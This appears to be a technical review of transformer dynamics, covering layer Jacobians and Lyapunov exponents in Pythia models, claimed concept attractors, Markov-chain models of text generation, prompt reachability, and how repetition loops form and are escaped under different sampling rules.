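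Farid measured the Jacobians of two small open models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. Versions of these models saved during training are public, so he could follow the change from random weights to the finished model. For each layer he took the largest factor $\sigma_l$ by which it can stretch a small disturbance, and corrected for the growth of the residual stream:

$$\tilde\Lambda_l=\ln\sigma_l-\ln\frac{\|x^{l+1}\|}{\|x^l\|}.$$

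He also computed the finite-time Lyapunov exponent $\Lambda$ of the whole stack. The coherence $\kappa$ compares the stack's largest stretch with the largest stretch its layers could produce together. It is 1 if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most.

| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
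|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average layer exponent $\tilde\Lambda_l$ | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent $\Lambda$ | 0.87 | 1.11–1.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence $\kappa$ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Training raised the typical layer's relative stretch from about twofold to about tenfold, but the exponent of the whole stack changed much less because the layers stretch different directions. Two layers that each stretch the same direction tenfold stretch it 100-fold together, but if they stretch perpendicular directions, no disturbance grows more than tenfold.

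The total growth is still large. For trained Pythia-160M, $\Lambda=0.58$ over 12 layers means that the most sensitive disturbance grows about a thousandfold, though some of this is growth of the residual stream itself, which $\Lambda$ does not correct for. With perfectly aligned layers, the factor would have exceeded $10^{13}$. These figures come from eight prompts of 16 tokens each, so they may not hold for longer texts or larger models.

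Larger models show a similar lack of alignment. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, three open models with 32 to 42 layers. They compared the directions that one layer amplified most with those that the next layer was most sensitive to, and found about as much overlap as random directions would have.

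They also multiplied the Jacobians of all layers and computed the effective rank of the product, a measure of how many directions carry most of the total stretching. It was 6.7 for Llama, out of 4,096 dimensions, and 5.9 for Gemma. OLMo allowed a comparison with random weights, and there training lowered the effective rank from about 326 to about 42. (Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a fall of two orders of magnitude, but these figures give a factor of eight.)

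The low effective ranks show that the network is far more sensitive to some disturbances than to others. They cannot establish the paper's conclusion that only about seven directions survive passing through Llama. A matrix that stretches one direction 300-fold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of only 1.7, yet it eliminates none of them.

Part of this unevenness comes from non-normality, which means that a matrix's eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another. Such a matrix can amplify a disturbance for a while even if all its eigenvalues are small. Take

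$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&10\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a disturbance of $(0,1)$ grows to length 10 after one step and takes ten steps to shrink to 0.2. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of each Jacobian in Llama and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. The eigenvalue test for attracting fixed points can therefore be badly misleading in a network of a few dozen layers.

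They also emphasize that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, and read this as evidence that trained models process information by rotation. But this figure does not distinguish a trained layer from a random matrix. A random real matrix with 4,096 rows has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex.

The more serious limitation is that they computed each Jacobian for a single token with no surrounding text, so the only attention weight is always 1. These Jacobians therefore contain no interaction between tokens and cannot be used to test whether attention pulls tokens together. Farid's Jacobians do include interactions, but they too measure how the result changes between two versions of a text, while the clustering theorems compare tokens within one text. All tokens of a text could merge at one point even if the position of that point depends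 strongly on the input.

### Near-zero exponents

Theory gives a reason to expect exponents near zero. In a wide fully connected network with random weights, each layer multiplies the difference between two similar inputs by roughly the same factor $\chi$. Over 100 layers, $\chi=0.9$ shrinks the difference to 0.00003 of its original size, and $\chi=1.1$ enlarges it about 14,000 times. Farid cites Schoenholz and colleagues (2016), who showed that very deep networks of this kind can be trained only near $\chi=1$, where the exponent $\ln\chi$ is zero.

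In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025), Tomihari and Karakida report a similar result for attention models that apply the same block repeatedly. The models performed well when their Lyapunov exponents were close to zero, and normalization helped limit the size of the Jacobians. For example, rescaling a vector of length 10 to length 1 also shrinks a small disturbance perpendicular to it tenfold.

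Pythia's exponents are clearly above zero, but this doesn't contradict Tomihari and Karakida's result, because their models have no feed-forward blocks, causal mask or positional encoding. The result is most relevant to "looped" transformers, which also reuse a block, although looped models in practice include these missing parts.

### Do concepts have attractors?

Prompts about the same subject can have similar internal representations even if they share few words. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 24, the representations of questions about *The Lord of the Rings* were close together and separate from those of questions about *Harry Potter* or *Star Wars*. Programming languages formed their clearest groups at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

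They call these groups attractors. In practice, they define a concept's attractor at a chosen layer as the average hidden state of its example prompts. When they passed the average for *Harry Potter* through the model's final matrix, the top tokens included "Hogwarts" and "wizard", and also the pound sign, which did not appear in the prompts.

The averages can be used to block unwanted answers. Chytas and Singh tested this on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to stop answering questions about certain fictional authors but keep its other abilities. They stored an average for each author and blocked any response whose hidden state was too similar to one of these averages. For the smallest set of authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 97.67% to 0.48%, and general performance stayed at 62.67. For the largest set, the overlap fell to 19.54% and performance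 to 61.34. ECO, a method that requires training and examples of what to keep, did better on that set, with an overlap of 6.94% and performance of 62.35. Chytas and Singh also used the averages to translate between programming languages, reduce hallucinations and generate synthetic data, and reported results that matched or exceeded those of specialized methods.

Comparing a new example with the average of each group is a standard way to classify data. It works whenever the groups are far enough apart, regardless of how the layers produced them, so none of this requires an attractor.

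The dynamical argument is that the layers up to the chosen one act like repeated applications of a single contraction,

$$\phi(v)=Mv+t,$$

where the matrix $M$ shrinks all distances. Chytas and Singh fit $M$, $t$ and the number of repetitions to the hidden states of each concept. But they require $M$ to be a contraction, so the fitted map has an attracting fixed point whatever the model does. A good fit is also easy to get. With $M=0$ and $t$ equal to the concept's average, $\phi$ sends every input to that average in one step, which fits well whenever the final states are close together. The fit thus restates the grouping and adds no evidence about how it arose.

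The grouping also does not meet the definition of an attractor. States in an attractor must stay there, but eight more layers follow layer 24 of Llama, and they have to produce different answers to "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" Nearby states must also return to an attractor after a disturbance, and clustering undisturbed prompts cannot test this. The groups also depend on what one counts as a concept. For example, English sentences from two datasets with different styles formed two groups.

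*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* reports how a model's output changes as its activations are moved step by step from one prompt's to another's. Within certain regions the output hardly changed, but at their borders small steps changed it a lot. Randomly initialized models had no such regions, and the borders became sharper with training and model size. The regions resemble basins of attraction, in that many starting points lead to nearly the same outcome, but they are not basins in the strict sense because the network runs only once from each starting point. They are compatible with the large exponents in Pythia, because an exponent measures only the most sensitive direction at a point, and a path between two prompts may not follow that direction.

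### What the idealized model is still good for

The idealized model does not describe a trained transformer, but it gives a baseline to compare one with. The theory suggests that clusters should appear without any training, and the controls confirm it, so finding clusters in a trained model is not enough to show that learning produced them. Fernando and Guitchounts also found structure before training. They grouped the coordinates of OLMo's residual stream by how their activations correlate, and in all 32 layers of the untrained model, these groups explained more of the Jacobian than random groupings did.

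The energy is similarly useful because a drop in it marks a layer where something other than attraction is acting on the tokens, and one can calculate how much each pair of tokens contributed to the drop. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* does this calculation and finds that specific pairs account for the drops. A researcher can then look for the attention head or feed-forward block that pushed those tokens apart.

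The theory is most directly relevant to models that reuse their layers. The tokens in such a model can merge when it runs for more steps than it did in training. In ALBERT-base, they merged within about twice the trained depth. In ALBERT-xlarge, which normally runs for 24 steps, they had not merged after 48, so the depth at which tokens merge has to be measured for each model.

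## Text generation as a random trajectory

A transformer runs its layers once for each new token, but the text can go on for thousands of steps. If the model draws its tokens at random, the text is the trajectory of a Markov chain whose states are contexts.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, write this chain as a table of transition probabilities. With a vocabulary of $v$ tokens and a window of at most $K$ tokens, the number of possible contexts is

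$$v+v^2+\dots+v^K.$$

Each context can be followed by only $v$ contexts, because each step appends one of $v$ tokens and, once the window is full, drops the oldest. The paper's toy example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 14 contexts. From 011 the chain can move only to 110 or 111. The six contexts with fewer than three tokens occur only at the start, and after that the chain stays among the eight full windows.

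Any model with a fixed vocabulary and window has such a table, so results that follow from finiteness alone are not specific to transformers. The long-run behavior depends on which transitions have probability zero, and the decoding rule affects which ones do.

### Cycles, exits and traps

Under greedy decoding, generation that never stops must eventually enter a cycle, because there are finitely many contexts and each has exactly one successor. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) concludes that this explains the repetitive loops in greedy text.

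The guaranteed cycle does not explain the loops seen in practice, because it may come far too late. If each context had a randomly chosen successor, the first repetition would typically take about as many steps as the square root of the number of contexts. For a vocabulary of 128,000 and a window of a million tokens, that square root has about 2.5 million digits. GPT-2 starts to loop within a few hundred tokens, before its window of 1,024 tokens is full. Until the window fills, each context is longer than the last, so none can have occurred twice.

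The argument also requires exact determinism. For greedy decoding, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists the conditions as fixed weights, a fixed prompt, fixed decoding settings and a fixed numerical environment. The argument further assumes that text is discarded once it leaves the window. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), the window instead moves along a string while new tokens are added to the string's far end, sometimes two at a time, so the unread part can grow without limit. The number of possible states is then infinite, and a deterministic run may never repeat. Similarly, if a software agent saves notes to files and reads them later, the files are part of the state.

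Plain sampling at a positive temperature gives every token a positive probability. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest probability of any token in any context. From any starting point, the chain generates a given text of $K$ tokens with probability at least $p_{\min}^K$. It can therefore reach any full window from any other, and it cannot stay forever in a smaller set of windows. Any apparent attractor in such text is at most metastable.

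The end-of-text token is an exception if the software stops there. Its probability is also at least $p_{\min}$ at every step, so the chance that a run lasts longer than $n$ tokens is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$, and every run eventually ends. Zekri and colleagues let the chain continue regardless. They prove that it has a unique stationary distribution, a set of long-run probabilities for all contexts that doesn't depend on the prompt. After $n\ge K$ steps, the probability of any context differs from its long-run value by at most

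$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps.

They infer that models with larger windows need more steps to converge, but an upper bound cannot show this. Since $\varepsilon$ is at most $v^{-K}$, the bound for GPT-2 stays close to 1 for more than $10^{4800}$ steps. A model that picked every token uniformly at random would have $\varepsilon=v^{-K}$, yet it would reach its stationary distribution after $K$ steps, once the prompt had left the window.

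The conclusion that every set of texts has an exit also depends on the fixed window. If the context keeps growing, the probability of leaving can shrink at every step. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, prove that a run repeating a passage has a positive chance of never leaving the loop if and only if the probabilities of leaving at successive repetitions have a finite sum. For example, the chance of never leaving is one half if these probabilities are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, but zero if they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

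Truncated sampling can create true traps even in a fixed window. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold $p$. If the most probable token reaches $p$ by itself, it is certain to be chosen. Min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's, so the most probable token is certain to be chosen when no other token reaches that fraction.

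Suppose each token of a 100-token passage has probability 0.95 given everything before it. Plain sampling produces the whole passage with probability 0.6%, whereas top-p sampling with $p=0.9$ always produces it, because only the most likely token is kept at each step. If the passage leads back to its own beginning and fills the context window, the same contexts recur in every repetition, so if top-p sampling allows no exit during one repetition, it never allows one. A chain may have several such loops, in which case its long-run behavior depends on the prompt.

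Truncation can also prevent a text from ever ending. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves that an older, recurrent type of model can end every text with probability one under plain sampling but never end under truncation, because truncation removes the end token at every step. Even plain sampling involves some truncation on a computer, because very small probabilities are rounded to zero. At $T=0.1$, a token 11 logits below the most likely token has a relative weight of $e^{-110}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

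### Residence time

Since plain sampling always leaves an exit, the useful question is how long a trajectory stays in one kind of text. Suppose a chain has two states, A and B. At each step it stays in A with probability 0.99 and in B with probability 0.9. In the long run, moves from A to B must be as frequent as moves from B to A, so the shares of time $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ satisfy

$$0.01\,\pi_A=0.1\,\pi_B,$$

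which gives $\pi_A=10/11$, or 91%. The residence time is the number of steps a visit lasts. Its average is 1 divided by the probability of leaving, which is 100 steps for A and 10 for B.

The share of time spent in a state does not determine the residence time, which is the average length of a visit. If the staying probabilities are 0.9999 for A and 0.999 for the other state, the chain still spends 91% of its time in A, but an average visit to A lasts 10,000 steps. A short run can also make A look like a trap when it is not. In the original chain, a run that starts in A has a 61% chance of staying there for all 50 steps.

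The residence time doesn't measure how long the starting point matters, either. After $n$ steps, the chance of being in A is $0.89^n$ higher for a run that started in A than for one that started in B. After 40 steps this difference is below one percentage point, even though an average visit to A lasts 100 steps, because runs that start in B soon move to A.

Average residence time grows roughly exponentially with inverse temperature, $1/T$. If staying and leaving correspond to two tokens, a staying probability of 0.99 at $T=1$ means a logit gap of about 4.6. The average visit then lasts about 11 steps at $T=2$, 9,800 at $T=0.5$ and nearly ten billion at $T=0.2$. Zekri and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small GPT-like model trained on a sequence of zeros and ones. The model reached its stationary distribution in about 30 steps at $T=2$ and 300 at $T=1$, but not within a million steps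 at $T=0.2$.

Sorting real contexts into two kinds does not generally give a Markov chain. If the probability of leaving is always 1% per step, a visit that has already lasted 90 steps is expected to continue for as long as one that has just begun. But in a conversation, a topic may become harder to leave as it fills more of the context. Estimating the leaving probability separately for short and long visits would test this. There is little evidence so far, and Farid lists both basins of attraction and long coherent stretches before drift as conjectures about generation.

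### What a prompt can reach

In a conversation, the user also adds tokens, so the chain has an outside input. Control theory studies which states such an input can bring about. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, point out that the network itself keeps no memory from one run to the next, and that the sliding window supplies it:

$$x_i(t+1)=x_{i+1}(t)\ \text{ for } i<K,\qquad x_K(t+1)=f(x(t))+\text{noise}.$$

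At each step, every token moves one place toward the front, and the model's output takes the last place. In their model of a conversation, the user and chatbot take turns adding one token. They call the last $\ell$ tokens controllable if the user can steer them to any desired sequence from any starting context.

Soatto and colleagues prove a necessary condition for controllability. Whatever the latest $\ell-2$ tokens are, each possible output must follow from some choice of the older ones. Their sufficient condition is much stronger, requiring that every output occur exactly once as the token at a certain place in the window takes every possible value and the others stay fixed. Greedy decoding of ordinary text is unlikely to meet this condition, because replacing one word far back often leaves the most likely next word unchanged. They prefer to describe the state by continuous vectors, for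 which a one-to-one map is more plausible, but users can enter only tokens. Their claim that trained chatbots are controllable among meaningful sentences depends on a postulate that the model maps meanings to meanings almost one-to-one.

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole growing text as the state. It defines the reachable set of a text as all outputs that the model can produce when a suitable prompt is placed before that text. The paper assumes greedy decoding because under plain sampling every output has some tiny probability, which would make reachability trivial. For a single attention head, it proves that some outputs lie outside the reachable set, with a limit that depends on how strongly the head's weight matrices can stretch a vector. The theorem does not cover a whole transformer.

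They also searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make three models (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b) continue Wikipedia passages with a chosen token. They found such a prompt more than 97% of the time when the chosen token was the passage's actual next token, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model had ranked as most likely. Some prompts of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. These percentages are lower limits, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists.

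A reachable output need not be part of an attractor. The experiment shows that a short, carefully chosen input can change the next token. Drift also depends on how long the effect lasts and how often ordinary messages would cause it, which the experiment does not measure.

### Networks of models

Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, describe a language model as a nonlinear autoregressive model, a time-series model that computes the probabilities of the next value from a fixed number of earlier ones. This is the same Markov chain in different notation. They prove nothing about the long-run behavior of a single model, but they have results for networks of models that read one another's answers.

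In one of their set-ups, many models answer the same question. In each round, one randomly chosen model reads its neighbors' current answers and updates its own. An answer counts as wrong, uncertain or correct. Let $\rho_b$ be the share of models in category $b$, and let $\kappa_{ab}(\rho)$ be the probability that an updating model moves from category $a$ to $b$. Under a mean-field assumption, which ignores who is connected to whom beyond an average effect, the shares in a very large network follow

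$$\frac{d\rho_b}{ds}=\sum_a \rho_a\,\kappa_{ab}(\rho)-\rho_b.$$

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that all starting shares lead to the same equilibrium if every $\kappa_{ab}$ is at least some $\varepsilon>0$ and the probabilities depend weakly enough on the shares. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, for example, the proof requires that moving 10% of the models from wrong to correct change an updating model's probability of any answer by at most three percentage points.

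This condition rules out strong conformity. Suppose there are only two categories, a share $x$ of the models is correct, and an updating model becomes correct with probability

$$0.1+0.8\,\frac{x^2}{x^2+(1-x)^2}.$$

The network then settles at about 11% correct if it starts below one half and at about 89% if it starts above. So the number of equilibria in a real network depends on how strongly its models follow one another, which experimenters have to measure. At equilibrium the shares stay constant, but individual models keep changing their answers.

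### What to count as the state

Researchers who look for attractors in generated text usually follow something smaller than the whole context. Each choice leaves something out:

| What researchers follow | What it leaves out | Can it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| all tokens so far | nothing | no |
| the latest $K$ tokens | text before the window | yes |
| the final-layer vector of the newest token | the other positions, which attention will read in the next step | yes, at least approximately |
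| a window of final-layer vectors | text before the window and the vectors in lower layers | yes, at least approximately |
| a sentence embedding | wording, word order and many details | yes, at least approximately |

The newest token's final-layer vector determines the probabilities of the next token but not what happens after that, so it is not enough to serve as the system's state. Suppose two stories have heroes with different names, and both have just reached the words "once upon". The next word is almost certainly "a" in both, so their final vectors may be nearly identical, but the stories will differ again when the hero's name comes up.

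*Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Li, 2025) follows this vector and groups its values using k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a given number of clusters. It interprets the clusters as attractor basins. A score for how well the clusters separate, ranging from $-1$ to 1, averaged 0.52, which the paper reports was higher than for a baseline with the time order shuffled. But neither k-means nor the score uses the order of the points, so shuffling the same vectors should not change the score, and the comparison cannot show that trajectories move toward the clusters.

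Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the attractors from the model's behavior rather than derive them from its weights. Their cluster score and two other measures helped predict text quality after they controlled for the model and the decoding settings. The measures may therefore be useful for monitoring text, but their ability to predict quality is not evidence of basins.

A sentence embedding, a single vector that represents the meaning of a passage, can make a moving trajectory look still. If a model writes a list of numbered items in similar words, the embedding may barely change while the numbers in the context keep rising.

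*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a special case in which the sentence itself is a complete state. A model repeatedly rewrites a sentence, each time receiving only the latest version and the same instruction. Because the model never sees earlier versions, if a sentence recurs under greedy decoding, the process has entered a true cycle.

### Why clustering over depth does not imply drift over turns

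The theorems about attention say that tokens can become more alike as they pass through the layers. It would be easy to conclude that a conversation must become more uniform as it goes on, but the layers start afresh at every generation step. A 61-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 separate passes of 61 steps, not one pass of 61,000. Each new token starts from its own embedding, not from the vector with which the previous pass ended. The vectors at earlier positions stay as they were, so convergence over depth does not accumulate from token to token. (This would be different in a model that fed its final vector back as the next input instead of a token.)

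Clustering over depth is also about how different positions within one text compare, whereas drift is about how the model's writing changes between turns, and neither implies the other. In a model whose attention blocks add nothing and whose feed-forward blocks act as a lookup table, tokens never interact, so attention cannot pull them together. The table can still map "yes" to "no" and "no" to "yes", which makes greedy decoding alternate between them forever. Conversely, even if all tokens merged in the last layer, the point where they merge could move as the text grows, so the output could keep changing.

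Zhang and colleagues conflate the two kinds of time. Their differential equation describes change from one layer to the next, but they measure how the final-layer vector changes from one token to the next. A smooth or clustered path over tokens therefore does not test their equation for the layers.

The length of the context does connect the two systems. Each pass processes a longer text than the last, which lowers the share of attention that any one token can receive unless attention becomes sharper. An instruction at the start could therefore lose influence even if no convergence carries over between passes. Predicting drift from this would require showing how much the smaller share changes the next-token probabilities, and whether the resulting text makes further departures from the instruction more likely.

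## Repetition loops and how a model leaves them

A language model in a repetition loop writes the same passage over and over. Farid recorded a ten-token loop in GPT-2 that reads "He was a man of great wealth and power." Researchers understand repetition loops better than any other attractor-like behavior in generated text, because loops are easy to detect and researchers can calculate exactly how likely the model is to leave one.

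Loops last because they reinforce themselves. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. The effect was stronger for sentences that the model gave a higher probability from the start, such as those from Wikipedia or books. Their probability came close to its maximum after a few repetitions.

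A model can learn to keep repeating itself from a very small share of its training data. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained a small transformer on walks through graphs. In one version, one training walk in a thousand consisted entirely of moves back and forth between two nodes. Once the trained model began to move back and forth, its probability of continuing rose toward one. When the training data left out those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant.

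A model that predicts text well should become more confident that a loop will continue the longer it goes on, even if the model wrote the loop itself. Suppose one document in a thousand is a pure loop, and every other document repeats itself with probability 0.3 at each opportunity. After six repetitions, there is a 58% chance that the document is a pure loop, and after ten, the chance is over 99%.

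### The escape law

While a model stays in a loop, its text is predictable, and so are its logits. Chance enters only through the sampler, which can continue the loop or pick another token. Suppose that only one token in the loop has a serious rival, and that its logit exceeds the rival's by a gap $\Delta$. The softmax formula then gives the chance of leaving during one cycle as

$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/T}}\approx e^{-\Delta/T},$$

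where the approximation holds if $\Delta$ is several times $T$. With $\Delta=3$, the chance is 4.7% at $T=1$, 0.67% at $T=0.6$ and 0.0045% at $T=0.3$.

A run survives $N$ cycles with probability $(1-r)^N$, which equals one half when $r\approx\ln 2/N$. The temperature at which half of all runs survive is therefore

$$T_{1/2}(N)\approx\frac{\Delta}{\ln(N/\ln 2)}.$$

For $\Delta=3$, half of the runs are still looping after 100 cycles at $T=0.60$, after 1,000 cycles at $T=0.41$, and after a million cycles at $T=0.21$. So no single temperature separates loops that end from loops that last. The dividing temperature depends on how long the model runs, though only through a logarithm.

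Farid points out that the formula has the same form as the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions, in which molecules must cross an energy barrier. The logit gap corresponds to the barrier, and sampling temperature to physical temperature. He therefore calls the smallest gap in a cycle the loop's barrier.

Real loops have many rivals, whose contributions $e^{-\Delta/T}$ to the chance of leaving add up. Suppose one rival has a gap of 3 and a hundred others have a gap of 6. At $T=0.3$ the hundred together contribute less than a hundredth as much as the one, but at $T=1$ they contribute about five times as much. The chance of leaving depends mostly on the nearest rival only when the temperature is low.

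The law follows from the softmax formula alone, so it holds for any model that samples this way. Experiments are needed to measure the gaps and how they change as the loop goes on.

### Three ways for a barrier to grow

Self-reinforcement means that the barrier $\Delta_c$ in cycle $c$ grows with $c$. Here a loop "locks" if it has a positive chance of never ending, which happens when the chances of leaving in successive cycles have a finite sum. Farid works out three cases:

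| Barrier in cycle $c$ | Chance of leaving in cycle $c$ | Does the loop lock? |
|---|---|---|
| linear: $\Delta_1+b(c-1)$ | falls by a factor $e^{-b/T}$ per cycle | yes, at every temperature |
| logarithmic: $\Delta_1+\gamma\ln c$ | falls like $c^{-\gamma/T}$ | only below $T=\gamma$ |
| saturating: approaches $\Delta_\infty$ | approaches a positive constant | never |

With $\Delta_1=3$, $b=0.5$ and one rival, the chance of ever leaving a loop whose barrier grows linearly is about 1.2% at $T=0.6$ and at most 13% at $T=1$. If the barrier saturates, every run eventually leaves the loop, but the expected number of cycles before leaving grows like $e^{\Delta_\infty/T}$ as the temperature falls.

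The logarithmic case has a sharp threshold, but it would be hard to see in practice. If $\Delta_1=3$ and $\gamma=0.5$, a run at $T=0.6$ is certain to leave the loop eventually, but about nine in ten runs would still be in it after 1,000 cycles.

In a real transformer the barrier cannot grow forever, because the final normalization limits the length of the last vector and the unembedding matrix is fixed, which together cap the logit gaps. The barrier can therefore grow linearly or logarithmically for only part of a loop. Under plain sampling, even the deepest loop is metastable: it may last a long time, but every step has some chance of ending it.

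### Loops in GPT-2 and Pythia

To measure barriers in real loops, Farid (November 2026) gave GPT-2 and Pythia-160M 40 short sentence openings, such as one about cold and cloudy weather. Each model continued each opening greedily for 320 tokens. In both models, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop. The median loop length was 23 tokens in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia-160M.

A single greedy run is enough to calculate the chance of leaving the loop at any temperature, because the logits along the loop do not depend on the sampler. Farid checked these calculations by sampling 128 continuations in each of several settings. The calculated and sampled probabilities of staying in the loop differed by at most 0.07, which is within sampling error.

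The barrier grew quickly. In GPT-2 its median was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With one rival and $T=0.5$, the increase from the second cycle to the twentieth would reduce the chance of leaving from 33% to 0.07% per cycle. In Pythia-160M the median rose from 0.47 in the second cycle to 2.77 in the tenth.

The saturating curve fit the data best of the three growth curves in 21 of the 36 loops tested in GPT-2 and 26 of the 37 tested in Pythia-160M. The barriers approached their ceilings within a few cycles, and the median ceiling was 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M. GPT-2's internal state also settled. The final-layer vector at a given place in the loop changed by about 51% of its length from one cycle to the next at first, and by about 1% in the twelfth cycle.

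The evidence for saturation is not conclusive, because a typical loop had room for at most 14 cycles. Chen and Wang tested much longer repetition by feeding eleven models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters the same passage up to 200 times. They measured the log-odds of the next loop token, which equal the gap if there is only one rival. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few repetitions, then kept rising slowly in most models. After 200 repetitions, they ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B. These figures are medians over all tokens in a passage, whereas escape depends mainly on the weakest token, so they do not contradict Farid's result. But they show that confidence can keep growing for many more repetitions than his runs allowed.

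In Farid's data, a typical GPT-2 loop had an even chance of surviving one cycle at $T=0.67$ and 1,024 cycles at $T=0.40$. (The second figure assumes the barrier stays at its last measured value.) The formula with a single rival ranked the loops almost correctly, but it gave temperatures that were too high by a median of 37% because it leaves out the many weaker rivals. A reduced model with a saturating barrier and several chances to leave per cycle had a smaller median error, between 9% and 25% over 4 to 256 cycles.

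Larger Pythia models had higher barriers:

| Model | Median barrier ceiling | $T_{1/2}$ for 16 cycles | $T_{1/2}$ for 256 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.6 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

All four models were trained on the same data in the same order, so size is the likely cause of the difference between them. Larger models predict repeated text more confidently, which makes loops harder to leave. Greedy decoding ended in a loop for 33 to 37 of the 40 prompts at every size, so the larger models fell into loops about as often as the smaller ones.

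### A narrow window for coherent text

Raising the temperature ends loops but eventually makes the text incoherent. Farid sampled three continuations of 200 tokens for each prompt at twelve temperatures. He called a text repetitive if it repeated more four-token sequences than 95% of human-written passages. He called it incoherent if it was less probable under another model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, than 90% of those passages.

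In GPT-2, 68% of the texts ended in an exact loop at $T=0.3$ and 27% at $T=0.5$. No texts looped at $T=0.9$, but most were incoherent. The share of coherent texts peaked at 82% at $T=0.8$ and was below 25% at both $T=0.6$ and $T=0.9$. In Pythia-160M, the share also peaked at $T=0.8$, reaching 71%. For 2 of the 40 prompts in GPT-2 and 5 in Pythia-160M, no tested temperature avoided both looping and incoherence.

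The tests were designed so that only 85% to 90% of the human passages would pass both, so GPT-2's 82% is close to the human level. But the tests measure only surprise and repetition, and a text can pass them without making sense. The window was also wider in larger models. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, more than half of the texts were coherent at every tested temperature from 0.7 to 0.9.

If loops were only a problem of too little noise, adding noise at the right moment should solve it. Farid tried three controllers on GPT-2:

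- The first raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop, just enough to make leaving likely, and then lowered it again. At a base temperature of 0.3, exact loops fell from 68% to 6% of texts. But the remaining 94% were still repetitive, so no text became coherent.
- Another deleted the loop back to its first token and sampled again from there. At $T=0.5$ this removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts stayed repetitive.
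- A feedback controller adjusted the temperature after every token, based on recent repetition and surprise. Depending on the settings, between 21% and 83% of texts were coherent. Without the three prompts that Farid had used for tuning, the best result was 82%, the same as at a fixed temperature of 0.8.

According to Farid, the controllers change the noise, but the trap is stored in the context. After an escape, at least some of the repeated text remains there, and the model continues to copy from it. The heating experiment is also some evidence for a basin of attraction, because repetition returned after heating pushed the text out of its loop. It does not show that the text returned to the same loop.

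### Truncation and penalties

Most deployed models do not use plain sampling. Top-p sampling discards every other token once the loop token's probability reaches $p$, so the model cannot leave the loop. For one rival with $\Delta=3$ and $p=0.9$, this happens at every temperature below 1.37 if the software applies the temperature before the top-p cutoff. Plain sampling at $T=1$ would leave the same loop within 14 cycles half of the time.

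In Chen and Wang's experiments, top-p sampling with $p=0.9$ could not leave the loop during the last ten repetitions for 71% to 100% of passages, depending on the model. For half of the sentences they tested, every token was locked after 5 to 71 repetitions.

Truncation may matter less in practice than these figures suggest. Chen and Wang also had models write structured text such as tables, lists and JSON, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At $T=0.6$ without truncation, Qwen3-4B looped until the limit in 53 of 360 texts. With its recommended sampler, which truncates, it did so in 59. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 40 and 54. Most of these loops therefore do not need a true lock, because a very small chance of leaving has nearly the same effect over 3,000 tokens.

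Another remedy is to lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. If this penalty is $d$ and the rival is a new token, the gap shrinks from $\Delta$ to $\Delta-d$. Chen and Wang show that success depends on whether the penalty can outgrow the model's preference for the loop. A presence penalty stays the same however often a token has appeared, and in ten of the eleven models, a penalty of strength 1.0 left at least 77% of passages locked. A frequency penalty over the whole context grows with every repetition, and it left no passages locked in the last ten repetitions.

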